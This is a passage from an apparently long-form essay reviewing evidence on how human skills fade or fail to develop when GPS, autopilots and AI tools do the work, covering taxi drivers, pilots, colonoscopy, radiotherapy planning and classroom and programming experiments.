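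In the raw figures, taxi and ambulance drivers were less than half as likely as the general population to die of Alzheimer's, as Harvard Magazine reports. But these drivers also died much younger, often before the age at which the disease usually appears. After adjustment, the figure for taxi drivers was about 40% below that for the general population. The result for ambulance drivers is based on only ten deaths from Alzheimer's.

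The percentages are also shares of all deaths, not the risk of getting the disease. If taxi drivers die more often from heart attacks, Alzheimer's will account for a smaller share of their deaths even if they develop it as often as anyone else. But that would also have lowered the share of deaths from vascular dementia, so it probably doesn't explain the whole result.

Selection is a more serious problem. People with a poor sense of direction may avoid driving a taxi or soon give it up, and they may also be at greater risk of Alzheimer's. Patel and colleagues reply that symptoms usually begin after people have stopped working, so the disease is unlikely to have forced many of them out of the job. That answers only part of the objection. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study reporting lower Alzheimer's deaths in certain professions*, the psychiatrist Robert Howard says it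 is just as likely that good navigators do well in these jobs and that their brains can take more damage before symptoms appear. They would have had this advantage before taking the job, whether or not driving a taxi helped them.

Patel and colleagues say their study can't establish cause and effect. They barely mention GPS, though they say American taxi drivers needed to do complex navigation "at least historically". Hugo Spiers, who worked on the London studies but not on this one, told BBC Science Focus in *Scientists (and taxi drivers) may have discovered the secret to beating dementia* that many of the drivers probably hadn't used GPS, so the results might change as habits change.

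Harvard Magazine asked Anupam Jena, one of Patel's co-authors, whether people should give up GPS to protect themselves. Jena was sceptical, because most people drive much less than taxi drivers, and mostly on familiar routes. Expecting the same benefit would be like expecting to gain as much from walking half a mile a day as from running six. Jena added that small differences in how people use the hippocampus might still slightly affect their risk, and hoped that researchers would run randomised trials of navigation exercises.

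### Where the comparison with blindness breaks down

A blind woman still needs to know where the kerb is and what her letters say. She has to find out by touch and hearing, so she practises using them all day. The driver who follows her phone's directions to the dentist has no reason to practise a substitute for planning the route, because the phone has already planned it.

Practice of this kind seems to matter a great deal. Makin, Cramer and colleagues (2013), in *Deprivation-related and use-dependent plasticity go hand in hand*, scanned people who had lost a hand or been born without one. Some relied mostly on their other hand, others on what remained of the arm. The cortex that would have served the missing hand responded to whichever limb they relied on. Makin has since argued that such responses don't amount to a new function, but they seem to depend on what people do every day. Similarly,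 the mice that lost the brain cells for one whisker regained strong responses only when they had to rely on that whisker.

Blindness also stops signals from the eyes, which may unmask weaker ones from touch and hearing. But when the driver navigates with her phone, she still sees the same streets, and no part of her brain loses its usual input.

No part of the brain is used only for planning routes. The hippocampus also helps a driver remember what her passenger told her last week, and the prefrontal cortex helps her plan everything else she does. Both keep working while her phone gives directions. Losing one skill therefore doesn't leave a large area of the brain without its main job, as being born blind does with the visual cortex.

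The loss is also only partial, because the driver still finds her own way around supermarkets, hospitals and friends' houses. Even Merabet and colleagues' blindfolded volunteers lost their extra response to touch within a day of seeing again. If a few hours of phone navigation each week freed any capacity in the driver's brain, she might well use it for navigation again the next time she walked to the shops.

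Age weakens the comparison further. Visual cortex responds most clearly to language in people blind from birth, but the driver gave up her maps as an adult. Her daughter has relied on a phone for as long as she has driven, but long before she started driving, she had learned her way around a house, a school and several streets.

Even when the brain reuses an area, the new job is often similar to the old one. Deaf cats located things by sight using an area that normally locates sounds. If this pattern holds, the driver might get better at another way of navigating, but probably not at contract law. Blind people's use of the visual cortex for language may be an exception, though they had a lifetime without sight to develop it.

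Research on taxi drivers gives some support to the idea that the brain can reuse capacity freed by a disused skill. Extreme expertise seems to compete with some other kinds of memory, and people who give it up may recover what they lost. Trainee drivers, men of average IQ whose average age was in the late thirties, could still learn an enormous amount. But they studied 35 hours a week to do it, and they didn't have to forget anything first.

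If the driver learns Portuguese from podcasts on her commute, her brain will change because she practised Portuguese, not because she forgot how to plan a route.

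## How practised skills fade when a machine does the task

Forgetting how to plan a route probably won't help the driver learn Portuguese, but it may not do her much harm. The harm depends on how much of the skill she loses and how quickly she could get it back. Most research on fading skills concerns people who learned a task and then stopped doing it altogether. Pilots and doctors who work with automatic systems differ because they carry on with the job while a machine does part of it.

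### How fast skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from studies that taught people a task, tested them, and retested them after a period without practice. People retested within a day had lost almost nothing. Those retested after more than a year scored about 1.3 standard deviations lower than at the end of training, so the average person had fallen to roughly the level of the weakest tenth of the original group. However, only three of the results covered a gap that long.

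The decline in between was uneven. People lost more in studies with gaps of one to seven days than in studies with gaps of one to three months, probably because the studies used different tasks. Skill at cognitive tasks, such as solving problems, faded more than skill at physical ones, with average losses of 1.15 and 0.75 standard deviations. Losses were also about three times as large when researchers measured accuracy as when they measured speed. Someone out of practice may therefore work nearly as fast as before but make more mistakes.

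A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), drew on 457 reports about skills that involve movement. It estimates that people who stop practising lose half their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months.

These figures may overstate how much skill experienced people lose. Most of the results that Arthur and colleagues used came from laboratory studies of people who had only recently learned the task. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* examined workplace-relevant training and found a smaller average loss, of 0.38 standard deviations, with no clear link between the size of the loss and the length of the gap. The driver had navigated her city for years, and earlier reviews concluded that practising well beyond competence slows forgetting, though Arthur and colleagues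 had too little data on such extra practice to confirm this.

People can usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. In the 1880s the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and found that he needed less time to learn them again. Some memory can remain even when a person can't recall it, and a reminder may bring much of it back. A person relearning a practical skill also knows what good performance looks like and still has related skills. A driver who has come to rely on GPS, for example, can still read a map and presumably remembers the rough layout of the area where she lives. Armies rely on faster relearning when they train reservists once or twice a year and expect a short refresher to be enough if the reservists are called up.

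Relearning can also hide how much skill people have lost. If a test gives them several attempts, they improve as they go, and their average score will be better than their first. In an emergency, they may get only one attempt. *Procedural skill retention and decay* warns researchers to separate relearning from skill loss.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), by a psychologist at University College London, is the classic account of why automation makes this worse. It is mainly about industrial plants, where computers had begun to run processes that people used to control by hand.

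Her argument starts with designers, who see the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. They leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate, mostly watching the system and taking over when something goes wrong. To take over, the operator must be able to control the process by hand. For example, an experienced operator can move a plant to a new temperature with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. But people lose this sense of timing when they don't use it, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice again. And because operators take over only when something is wrong, they probably need more skill than usual when they do.

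The operator must also work out what has gone wrong. People learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and they recall this knowledge more easily if they use it often. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing, and Bainbridge reports that those who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. An operator who has to take over when an alarm sounds has no time to do this.

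Watching the system is no easier. Even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes, so designers add an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. To keep operators alert, managers may make them write down readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. The problem is deeper if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, since the operator may then be unable to tell whether a particular decision is right.

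Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or giving them time on a simulator, though a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. She concludes that the most successful systems may require the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in and so get less practice than operators at a plant with daily alarms.

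Bainbridge bases much of this on general facts about memory and attention, and offers few measurements of how much skill operators had lost. Airline pilots are a good test case because they have worked with reliable automation for decades and can practise in very realistic simulators.

### Pilots without their computers

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at NASA. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Eleven said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot for practice, but only two also switched off the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. None practised navigating by radio beacon, a skill they had all learned as trainees but that a computer now made unnecessary.

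The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up well. When they approached the airport area without autopilot or flight director, they went off course on only one of 48 assigned courses. They strayed more than 300 feet from five of 48 assigned altitudes, compared with one of 48 on autopilot, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

They had much more trouble when Casner and colleagues took away the navigation computer and asked them to keep track of the flight themselves.

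| Task without the navigation computer | Pilots who made a significant error (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Tuning in the radio beacon | 1 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
| Staying above the minimum height | 3 |
| Flying the right heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind. The pilots still knew how to work the old equipment. They made errors because they didn't check the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next. The driver would probably have a similar problem without her phone. She could still steer, but she might lose track of where she was.

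Casner and colleagues then secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and made instruments fail. The pilots nearly always said something was wrong, but many did not follow it up. When one altimeter gave a false reading, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it away from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were correct. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 let the aircraft slow nearly to a stall, and half of the pilots set off the stall warning four or more times.

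The researchers also asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without aids. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors. Airlines automate cockpits partly so that pilots can pay more attention to the progress of the flight, and Casner and colleagues suggest that the result depends on "how pilots choose to invest their free time". This is one of the few studies to look directly at how people use the attention that automation frees. The link with errors is only a correlation, though, and pilots whose minds wander may also be less careful in other ways.

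A bigger weakness of the study is that nobody had tested these pilots before they got used to automation. Some of them may never have been good at diagnosing a blocked airspeed sensor. The confederate in the co-pilot's seat also refused to point out problems that a real co-pilot would have mentioned. But the pattern agrees with a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, who trained people to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees controlled the aircraft almost as well as before, but their memory for procedures was much worse. The pattern also fits Arthur and colleagues' finding that cognitive skills fade more than physical ones.

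### The Polish colonoscopy study

Doctors use colonoscopy to find and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one is a standard measure of quality, because patients of doctors who find more adenomas are less likely to develop cancer later. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

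*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 as part of a trial. The system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

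| | Before AI arrived | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been in practice for almost 28 years on average. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Detection of the most dangerous growths did not fall. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and they found eight cancers afterwards compared with six before.

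#### Other explanations

Several other things changed at the same time as the AI was introduced, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects from the AI's. In January 2022 Poland suspended its national screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking, but the researchers had no record of how long the doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which is when most of the inspection happens. The new patients may also have been less likely to have adenomas. They were slightly younger, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of all patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations. It found no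 other study that directly tested whether clinicians get worse without AI after using it.

The results with the AI switched on also give some reason for doubt. An earlier randomised trial found that the same system raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken these doctors from 28% to about 34%, but they reached only 25%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered from using it. That may be right, but a change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection both with and without the AI.

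Detection also fell most at the centres that had started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The five female doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, account for about two thirds of the overall drop. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance.

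Even if the AI did cause the drop, it would be odd to call this the fading of a disused skill, because the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI throughout the second period. Three months of part-time help also seems very little to undo 28 years of practice. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps. If the doctors had got into the habit of waiting for the AI to mark polyps, they might have been able to drop it quickly once told about it. The patients whose adenomas they missed would be no better off under this explanation, but the remedy would not be retraining.

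#### Later evidence

Later research is more encouraging. Okumura and colleagues followed one centre, which had AI in half of its examination units, for three years and found no sign of deskilling. A commentary on their work, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a "reassuring signal". The study was also observational, and the centre's doctors may have been unusually careful, but three years is a much better test of lasting loss of skill than three months.

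Most patients care more about what their doctor finds with the AI than without it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US health system for veterans. Facilities with an AI device found significantly more adenomas, whether their doctors had been good or poor at finding them. If the device is always available, this gain could easily outweigh a modest loss of unaided skill. The result doesn't show how well the same doctors would do if the device broke.

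### A year with cancer specialists

The doctors in Poland may not have noticed any change in themselves, but *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) describes professionals who did. The researchers spent a year with 42 staff of a North American hospital system that had begun using AI to draft radiation treatment plans for cancer. Each plan has to deliver enough radiation to kill the tumour while sparing the healthy organs around it. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and sat with staff 52 times as they thought aloud over their work.

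Planning became 15% faster and the plans were slightly better. But one planner who used to draw up three or four alternatives by hand now often stopped at one or two, because the AI's version looked good enough. A senior doctor said "My intuition is rusting", and explained that he less often sensed immediately that something was wrong with a plan. By the ninth month, at least three planners said they had become slower at working by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI, they managed it but took longer than they used to.

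Of the evidence here, this comes closest to describing skills as they fade, but it is weak evidence of how much the staff had lost. The exercise was informal, and the researchers don't report timings from before the AI arrived. Nearly everything else is what people said about themselves, some of it in workshops where they drew comic strips about their relationship with the AI, which may encourage people to tell a story of decline. The researchers also changed the software during the year, adding a display of which colleagues had altered a plan and why, so the staff weren't using the AI just as the hospital had bought it.

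Some staff had found ways to keep in practice. One made a plan without AI every week. A physicist had his team predict the AI's plan before running it, and whoever came closest won a coffee. This is a clever way to practise because it takes little time and gives immediate feedback, but it teaches people to match the AI's plan, which may be wrong.

### Surveys on critical thinking

Newspapers often support claims about AI and mental decline with two surveys from 2025, which are weaker evidence than any of these studies. Gerlich surveyed 666 people in Britain and found that those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking. Lee and colleagues, whom Ehsan and colleagues cite, asked 319 people about times they had used generative AI at work. The more confidence people had in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported doing.

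Both surveys rely largely on self-reports, and neither followed people over time. People who dislike effortful thinking may simply use AI more, just as people who get lost easily may use GPS more. Lee and colleagues also asked how much thinking people did on particular tasks, not how well they could think. Someone who checks a reliable tool less carefully may be saving effort sensibly, as the release premise would predict. To find out whether the same people could still think critically without AI, researchers would need to test them without it.

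Following people for longer helps only if researchers also measure the right thing. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months, during which daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%. The fall in accuracy they report, from 95% to 48%, is the difference between their easiest problem and their hardest. With 21 to 36 people in each round, some new each time, and no comparison group, the study can't show whether anybody's skills declined.

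### When fading matters

There is fairly good evidence that people's unaided skills fade when they stop doing a task altogether, and that they get worse at keeping mental track of a situation when a machine tracks it for them. Whether this does any harm depends partly on how often the machine fails. People get little practice at working without a tool that hardly ever fails, as with the driver's phone. Regular practice sessions can make up for this, as they do for the doctor who makes a plan by hand each week, but an employer has to be willing to pay for them. When a physicist in Ehsan and colleagues' study asked for manual practice time, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster."

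It also matters whether anyone can tell when something goes wrong. A dead phone is obvious, but a doctor who misses an adenoma sees what looks like a healthy bowel, and the patient may not find out for years. The Polish centres could detect a drop in unaided performance only because a trial kept switching their AI off. A hospital that used the AI every day would have no unaided results to compare, and could go on believing that its doctors were as good as ever. The administrator who doubted that anyone would pay for manual practice also asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?" That is a fair question, and a hospital can answer it only by periodically testing its doctors without the AI.

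Finally, a lost skill does less damage if people have time to recover it. The planners who had slowed down could still produce a plan, and most patients could probably wait an extra day for one. If the AI were down for a month, the staff would regain much of their speed through practice, though the queue would grow in the meantime. Bainbridge advises designers to make a process shut down automatically when something goes wrong, if shutting it down is simple and cheap. The driver can do much the same by pulling over to work out where she is. A pilot whose aircraft is about to stall has only a few seconds, too little time to relearn anything.

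All these people would be relearning a skill they once had. In 1983, Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

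## What people learn when the machine does the work from the start

The driver's daughter belongs to that next generation. She has never planned a route across town, so she has no old skill to refresh. We can't learn much about her from either of the usual comparisons. Most GPS studies tested adults who already had some ability to find their way. The comparison with blindness fits neither her nor her mother well, because with a phone they don't need to practise a substitute skill.

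Never-skilling may also do more harm than deskilling, because the mother could probably relearn her skill fairly quickly, while the daughter would start from nothing. Some skills also matter mainly because others depend on them. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that people can use a tool to do fractions, but can't get far in algebra without understanding fractions. On the other hand, someone who never learns a skill saves the time it would have taken, which is three or four years for a London taxi driver.

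Researchers have studied never-skilling indirectly by randomly assigning people to learn something small with or without AI, then testing everyone without AI. To measure it directly, they would have to let some people grow up with a tool and others without it.

### School mathematics with two versions of GPT-4

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions. In each session, students practised problems on material already covered in class, then took an exam without any help.

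During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes. A second also had a chat program much like ChatGPT, built on GPT-4. A third had a tutoring version of the same model, which teachers had helped design and which gave hints instead of answers. Students with the ChatGPT-like program scored 48% higher in practice than those with only books, but 17% lower in the exam. Students with the tutoring version scored 127% higher in practice than those with only books, and about the same as them in the exam.

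The tutoring version prevented the harm, but none of its large advantage in practice carried over to the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have badly overestimated what both AI groups had learned, and the students overestimated it too. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that students with the plain version often asked for solutions and copied them, but didn't think they had learned any less. Those with the tutoring version more often asked for help or tried an answer themselves.

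The tutoring version withheld answers and also drew on guidance from teachers about the material, so the trial can't show which of the two changes protected the students.

### Programmers and a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied adults learning something new for work. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI models for programming, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant, which would write the entire solution if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

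The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. On average they weren't significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI. However, all 26 AI users finished both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned to spot them.

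Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
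| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The two people with the highest average had let the AI write their code, and the four with the lowest had mostly been trying to get their code to work. So writing the code oneself doesn't seem to be what matters. But the groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to work. Someone curious enough to ask how a finished program works would probably have learned more with any tool.

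People also find it hard to do without AI when it is available. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of those assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about a quarter did so despite stricter warnings.

### A quarter of an hour of help

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 Americans online for three larger experiments. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, loaded with the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and get the solution. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

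| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably larger than the true effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying from the AI. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, so more people who were weak at fractions remained in the AI group.

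In the second experiment, the researchers fixed this by testing everyone on easy fractions beforehand. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked examples and later removed it, so that both groups lost a form of help. The gap in problems solved shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. In the third experiment, people answered questions about reading passages like those in American college admissions tests. The gap was 13 points, and people who had used AI skipped significantly more questions.

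The participants were adults who could already do simple fractions, and 15 minutes is too short to lose that ability. They had missed some practice, and some may have lost patience. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people have seen a machine solve problems in seconds, working alone feels slower and harder than before. The researchers tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

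In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification. Asking for answers may not have caused this gap, even though the groups had done about equally well on the pretest. People who said they had ignored the AI solved 89%, compared with 77% for those who had never had it. Ignoring the AI can't have taught them more than not having it, so they must have been more able or more determined from the start, and the three easy pretest problems failed to detect this. The people who asked for answers may also have differed from the start in ability or determination.

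### Discouraging people from asking for answers

Maier and colleagues repeated the fractions experiment in August 2026 with 704 British adults and an assistant that gave only guidance unless someone explicitly asked for more. Fewer than 40% of the people given this assistant ever asked it for a complete answer. In the final test, people who had practised with it solved 62% of the problems and those who had practised alone solved 65%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss as large as the one in Liu's second experiment.

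Maier and colleagues attribute the milder result to the small extra effort of asking for an answer. Another possible reason is that they told people in advance they would be tested without AI. In Grinschgl's pattern-copying experiments, a similar warning led people to remember more.

The feedback that made people ask for fewer answers also seems to have improved their test scores. After each problem, it described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. People who received it had about one and a half times the odds of solving a test problem, although the interval (0.98 to 2.33) just includes 1, which would mean no effect. Maier and colleagues assigned the feedback at random, so this is better evidence than a comparison of people who chose to ask for answers with people who didn't. But people who received the feedback only did about as well as those who had practised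 alone. Offering extra points for using less help made people consult the assistant less often, but didn't raise their scores.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 graduates solve puzzles by using clues to put six objects in order. Each solved puzzle earned one point. During a 20-minute middle phase, some participants could press a button that revealed where one object belonged. To discourage them from asking for help, the researchers deducted 0.1 or 0.18 points for each press. The help came from a simulated AI that was always right.

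Afterwards, everyone solved puzzles without help. The three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for the expensive-help group and 92 for the group that had had no help. Most people in every group got better during the study, so cheap help seems to have slowed their learning without preventing it. The number of times people asked for help didn't predict how much they improved. People who spent more of their time thinking before they asked did improve more, though the link was weak and the researchers hadn't assigned anyone to think longer.

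In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues at Microsoft had 297 office workers write two briefs with AI. To make some of them think before the AI drafted the first brief, the researchers gave them a planning tool that required them to specify their goals and break the task into parts. These workers produced slightly better briefs than the others, including the second time, when they no longer had the tool. They also found the AI less helpful and the work more demanding.

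Everyone had AI for both briefs, so the study doesn't show what they could write without it. The only unaided test came three days later, when Kewenig and colleagues asked participants what the briefs had been about. Only about half replied. Among them, 65% of the people who had planned remembered the topic of the first brief, compared with 46% of those who had used AI in the ordinary way.

### Essays and brain activity

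The study that made the most headlines is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT. They asked 54 people from universities around Boston to write short essays in three sessions. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and a third used neither. Everyone wore a cap of electrodes that recorded electrical activity at the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). The researchers estimated how strongly signals in different parts of the brain were linked, and found that the links were strongest in people who wrote unaided and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two of the 18 people in each of the other groups.

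The study can't show that ChatGPT damages the brain, as some reports claimed, because EEG records the brain's activity at the time, not the condition of its tissue. People who let a machine write an essay do less of the writing, so one would expect their brain activity to differ even without any damage. Stronger links between brain regions aren't always better either, since they can also reflect the difficulty of a task. Kosmyna and colleagues asked journalists not to use words such as "damage".

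A lasting effect would have to appear after people stopped using the AI. In a fourth session, nine of the ChatGPT users wrote without it, and their brain signals were less strongly linked than those of the unaided group in its later sessions. But the unaided group had already practised writing without AI in the study, while the nine were doing so for the first time. They may have had less practice, which would be a small case of never-skilling rather than a sign of injury. With only nine people, even that explanation is uncertain.

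The memory result is more convincing because the difference is so large. It also agrees with the experiments on saved files and copied patterns.

### When AI helps people learn

Some of the evidence is encouraging. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people. Those who received help written by ChatGPT while practising mathematics improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those who had no help. Help written by human tutors produced a smaller gain than ChatGPT's, but the difference wasn't significant.

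The broadest survey is a Stanford review from November 2026 by Walker, Fesler and colleagues. They screened 1,686 papers on AI in education and found 52 with strong evidence of cause and effect, 42 of them about tools for students. Students who used AI to do their work often did worse later without it. Students who used it to understand material sometimes learned more, but in several studies they did no better than with ordinary materials.

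One study they describe is closer to everyday life than most experiments because nobody told the students to use AI. Rismanchian and colleagues examined records from an online mathematics platform from before and after ChatGPT's release. Students began to spend less time on practice problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs, which were harder to enter. In supervised tests, they also did worse on the easily pasted kind relative to the graph problems. Most of the obvious alternative explanations would affect both kinds of problem.

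Few of the studies followed students for long. Some found that gains from AI lasted between three days and a week, but Walker and colleagues found no evidence yet of long-term gains. Most of the evidence of harm is short-term too.

#### Replacing effort and directing it

Much of this evidence fits the rule that people learn less when a tool replaces the effort they would have learned from, and can learn as much or more when it directs that effort, for example by pointing out a mistake. Wu and colleagues cite a chess experiment by Poulidis and colleagues that tested something close to this. In that experiment, the effects of AI help depended on whether it showed players what to do or only where to look.

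Other results show that more effort doesn't always lead to more learning. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which college students learned more when they got the correct answer and an explanation immediately than when a chatbot withheld the answer and offered hints and encouragement. Kewenig and colleagues cite another experiment in which people practised writing cover letters with an AI tool that showed them good examples. They put in less effort than others but later wrote better letters without help, even compared with people who had feedback from human editors.

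These results make sense if some effort teaches people very little. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, programmers without AI lost time on details of Python unrelated to the library they were supposed to be learning. An AI handling those details would have left them more time for the library. Similarly, someone who has never seen a good cover letter may learn more from reading one than from spending an hour guessing how to write one. Learning seems to depend on whether people still do the thinking that the task is meant to teach. An example or a full answer can either prompt that thinking or replace it.

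People can't learn from an explanation they don't read. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a person playing the board game Othello with an AI assistant. The player's first message was "Where?!" and the next four were all "now?". The assistant often gave a general principle along with the move it recommended, but the conversation lasted only 68 seconds, which was probably too short for the player to absorb any of these principles.

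Most of the direct support for the rule comes from people who chose how to use the AI, as in Shen and Tamkin's six groups and Liu's second experiment. Among the randomised comparisons, the Turkish trial and Maier's feedback experiment support it, but Cao's result shows that making students work for an answer can backfire. The rule is plausible and agrees with what teachers have long believed about homework, but designers can't yet use it to decide exactly when to give an answer.

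### Professional Go players

The most encouraging case is Go, a board game in which computers were much weaker than professionals until Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the move the program would have chosen.

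Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more previously unrecorded moves, and these new moves were more often good. If the players had only memorised the programs' most common openings, their play might have become more alike, though some of the gain may still come from memorised sequences.

The study has no comparison group, because every professional could learn from the programs. It also scored moves with the same kind of program that the players were studying, so a player who imitated the program would tend to score higher. This matters less than in most fields, because the programs beat every human player, which makes their evaluations a strong guide to the quality of a move.

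Professionals study with the programs but can't consult them during a tournament game. A player who asks for the best move without trying to understand it wastes his time, because he will soon face a position that the program hasn't shown him. Professionals therefore have a strong reason to use the programs to direct their effort, and they can soon tell from their results whether they have learned anything.

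Access to a superhuman chess program doesn't guarantee that players will improve. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) examined 3,000 people who played chess online and could have a program analyse their games against computer opponents. The total number of games the program analysed for them had no significant link with how accurately they later played against people. There was some sign that having their defeats analysed helped, but only in one version of the statistical analysis. Amateurs who play for fun may just glance at the program's feedback and start another game.

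The Go players also had years of training before they could use these programs, so their success doesn't show that beginners would do as well. The professionals now growing up with superhuman programs will provide a better test, but they too will have to play without them, whereas the driver's daughter may never have to drive without her phone. She could guess the route before she looks, as a Go player guesses a move before checking the program, but she has little reason to.

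## Whether workers move on to higher-level work

The driver's daughter doesn't have to plan routes because her phone does it, but nobody makes sure she puts the saved effort to better use. Schools and employers can move people on to harder work by setting harder problems or offering different jobs. Schools did this fairly well with calculators, but workplaces have a much more mixed record.

### Calculators in the classroom

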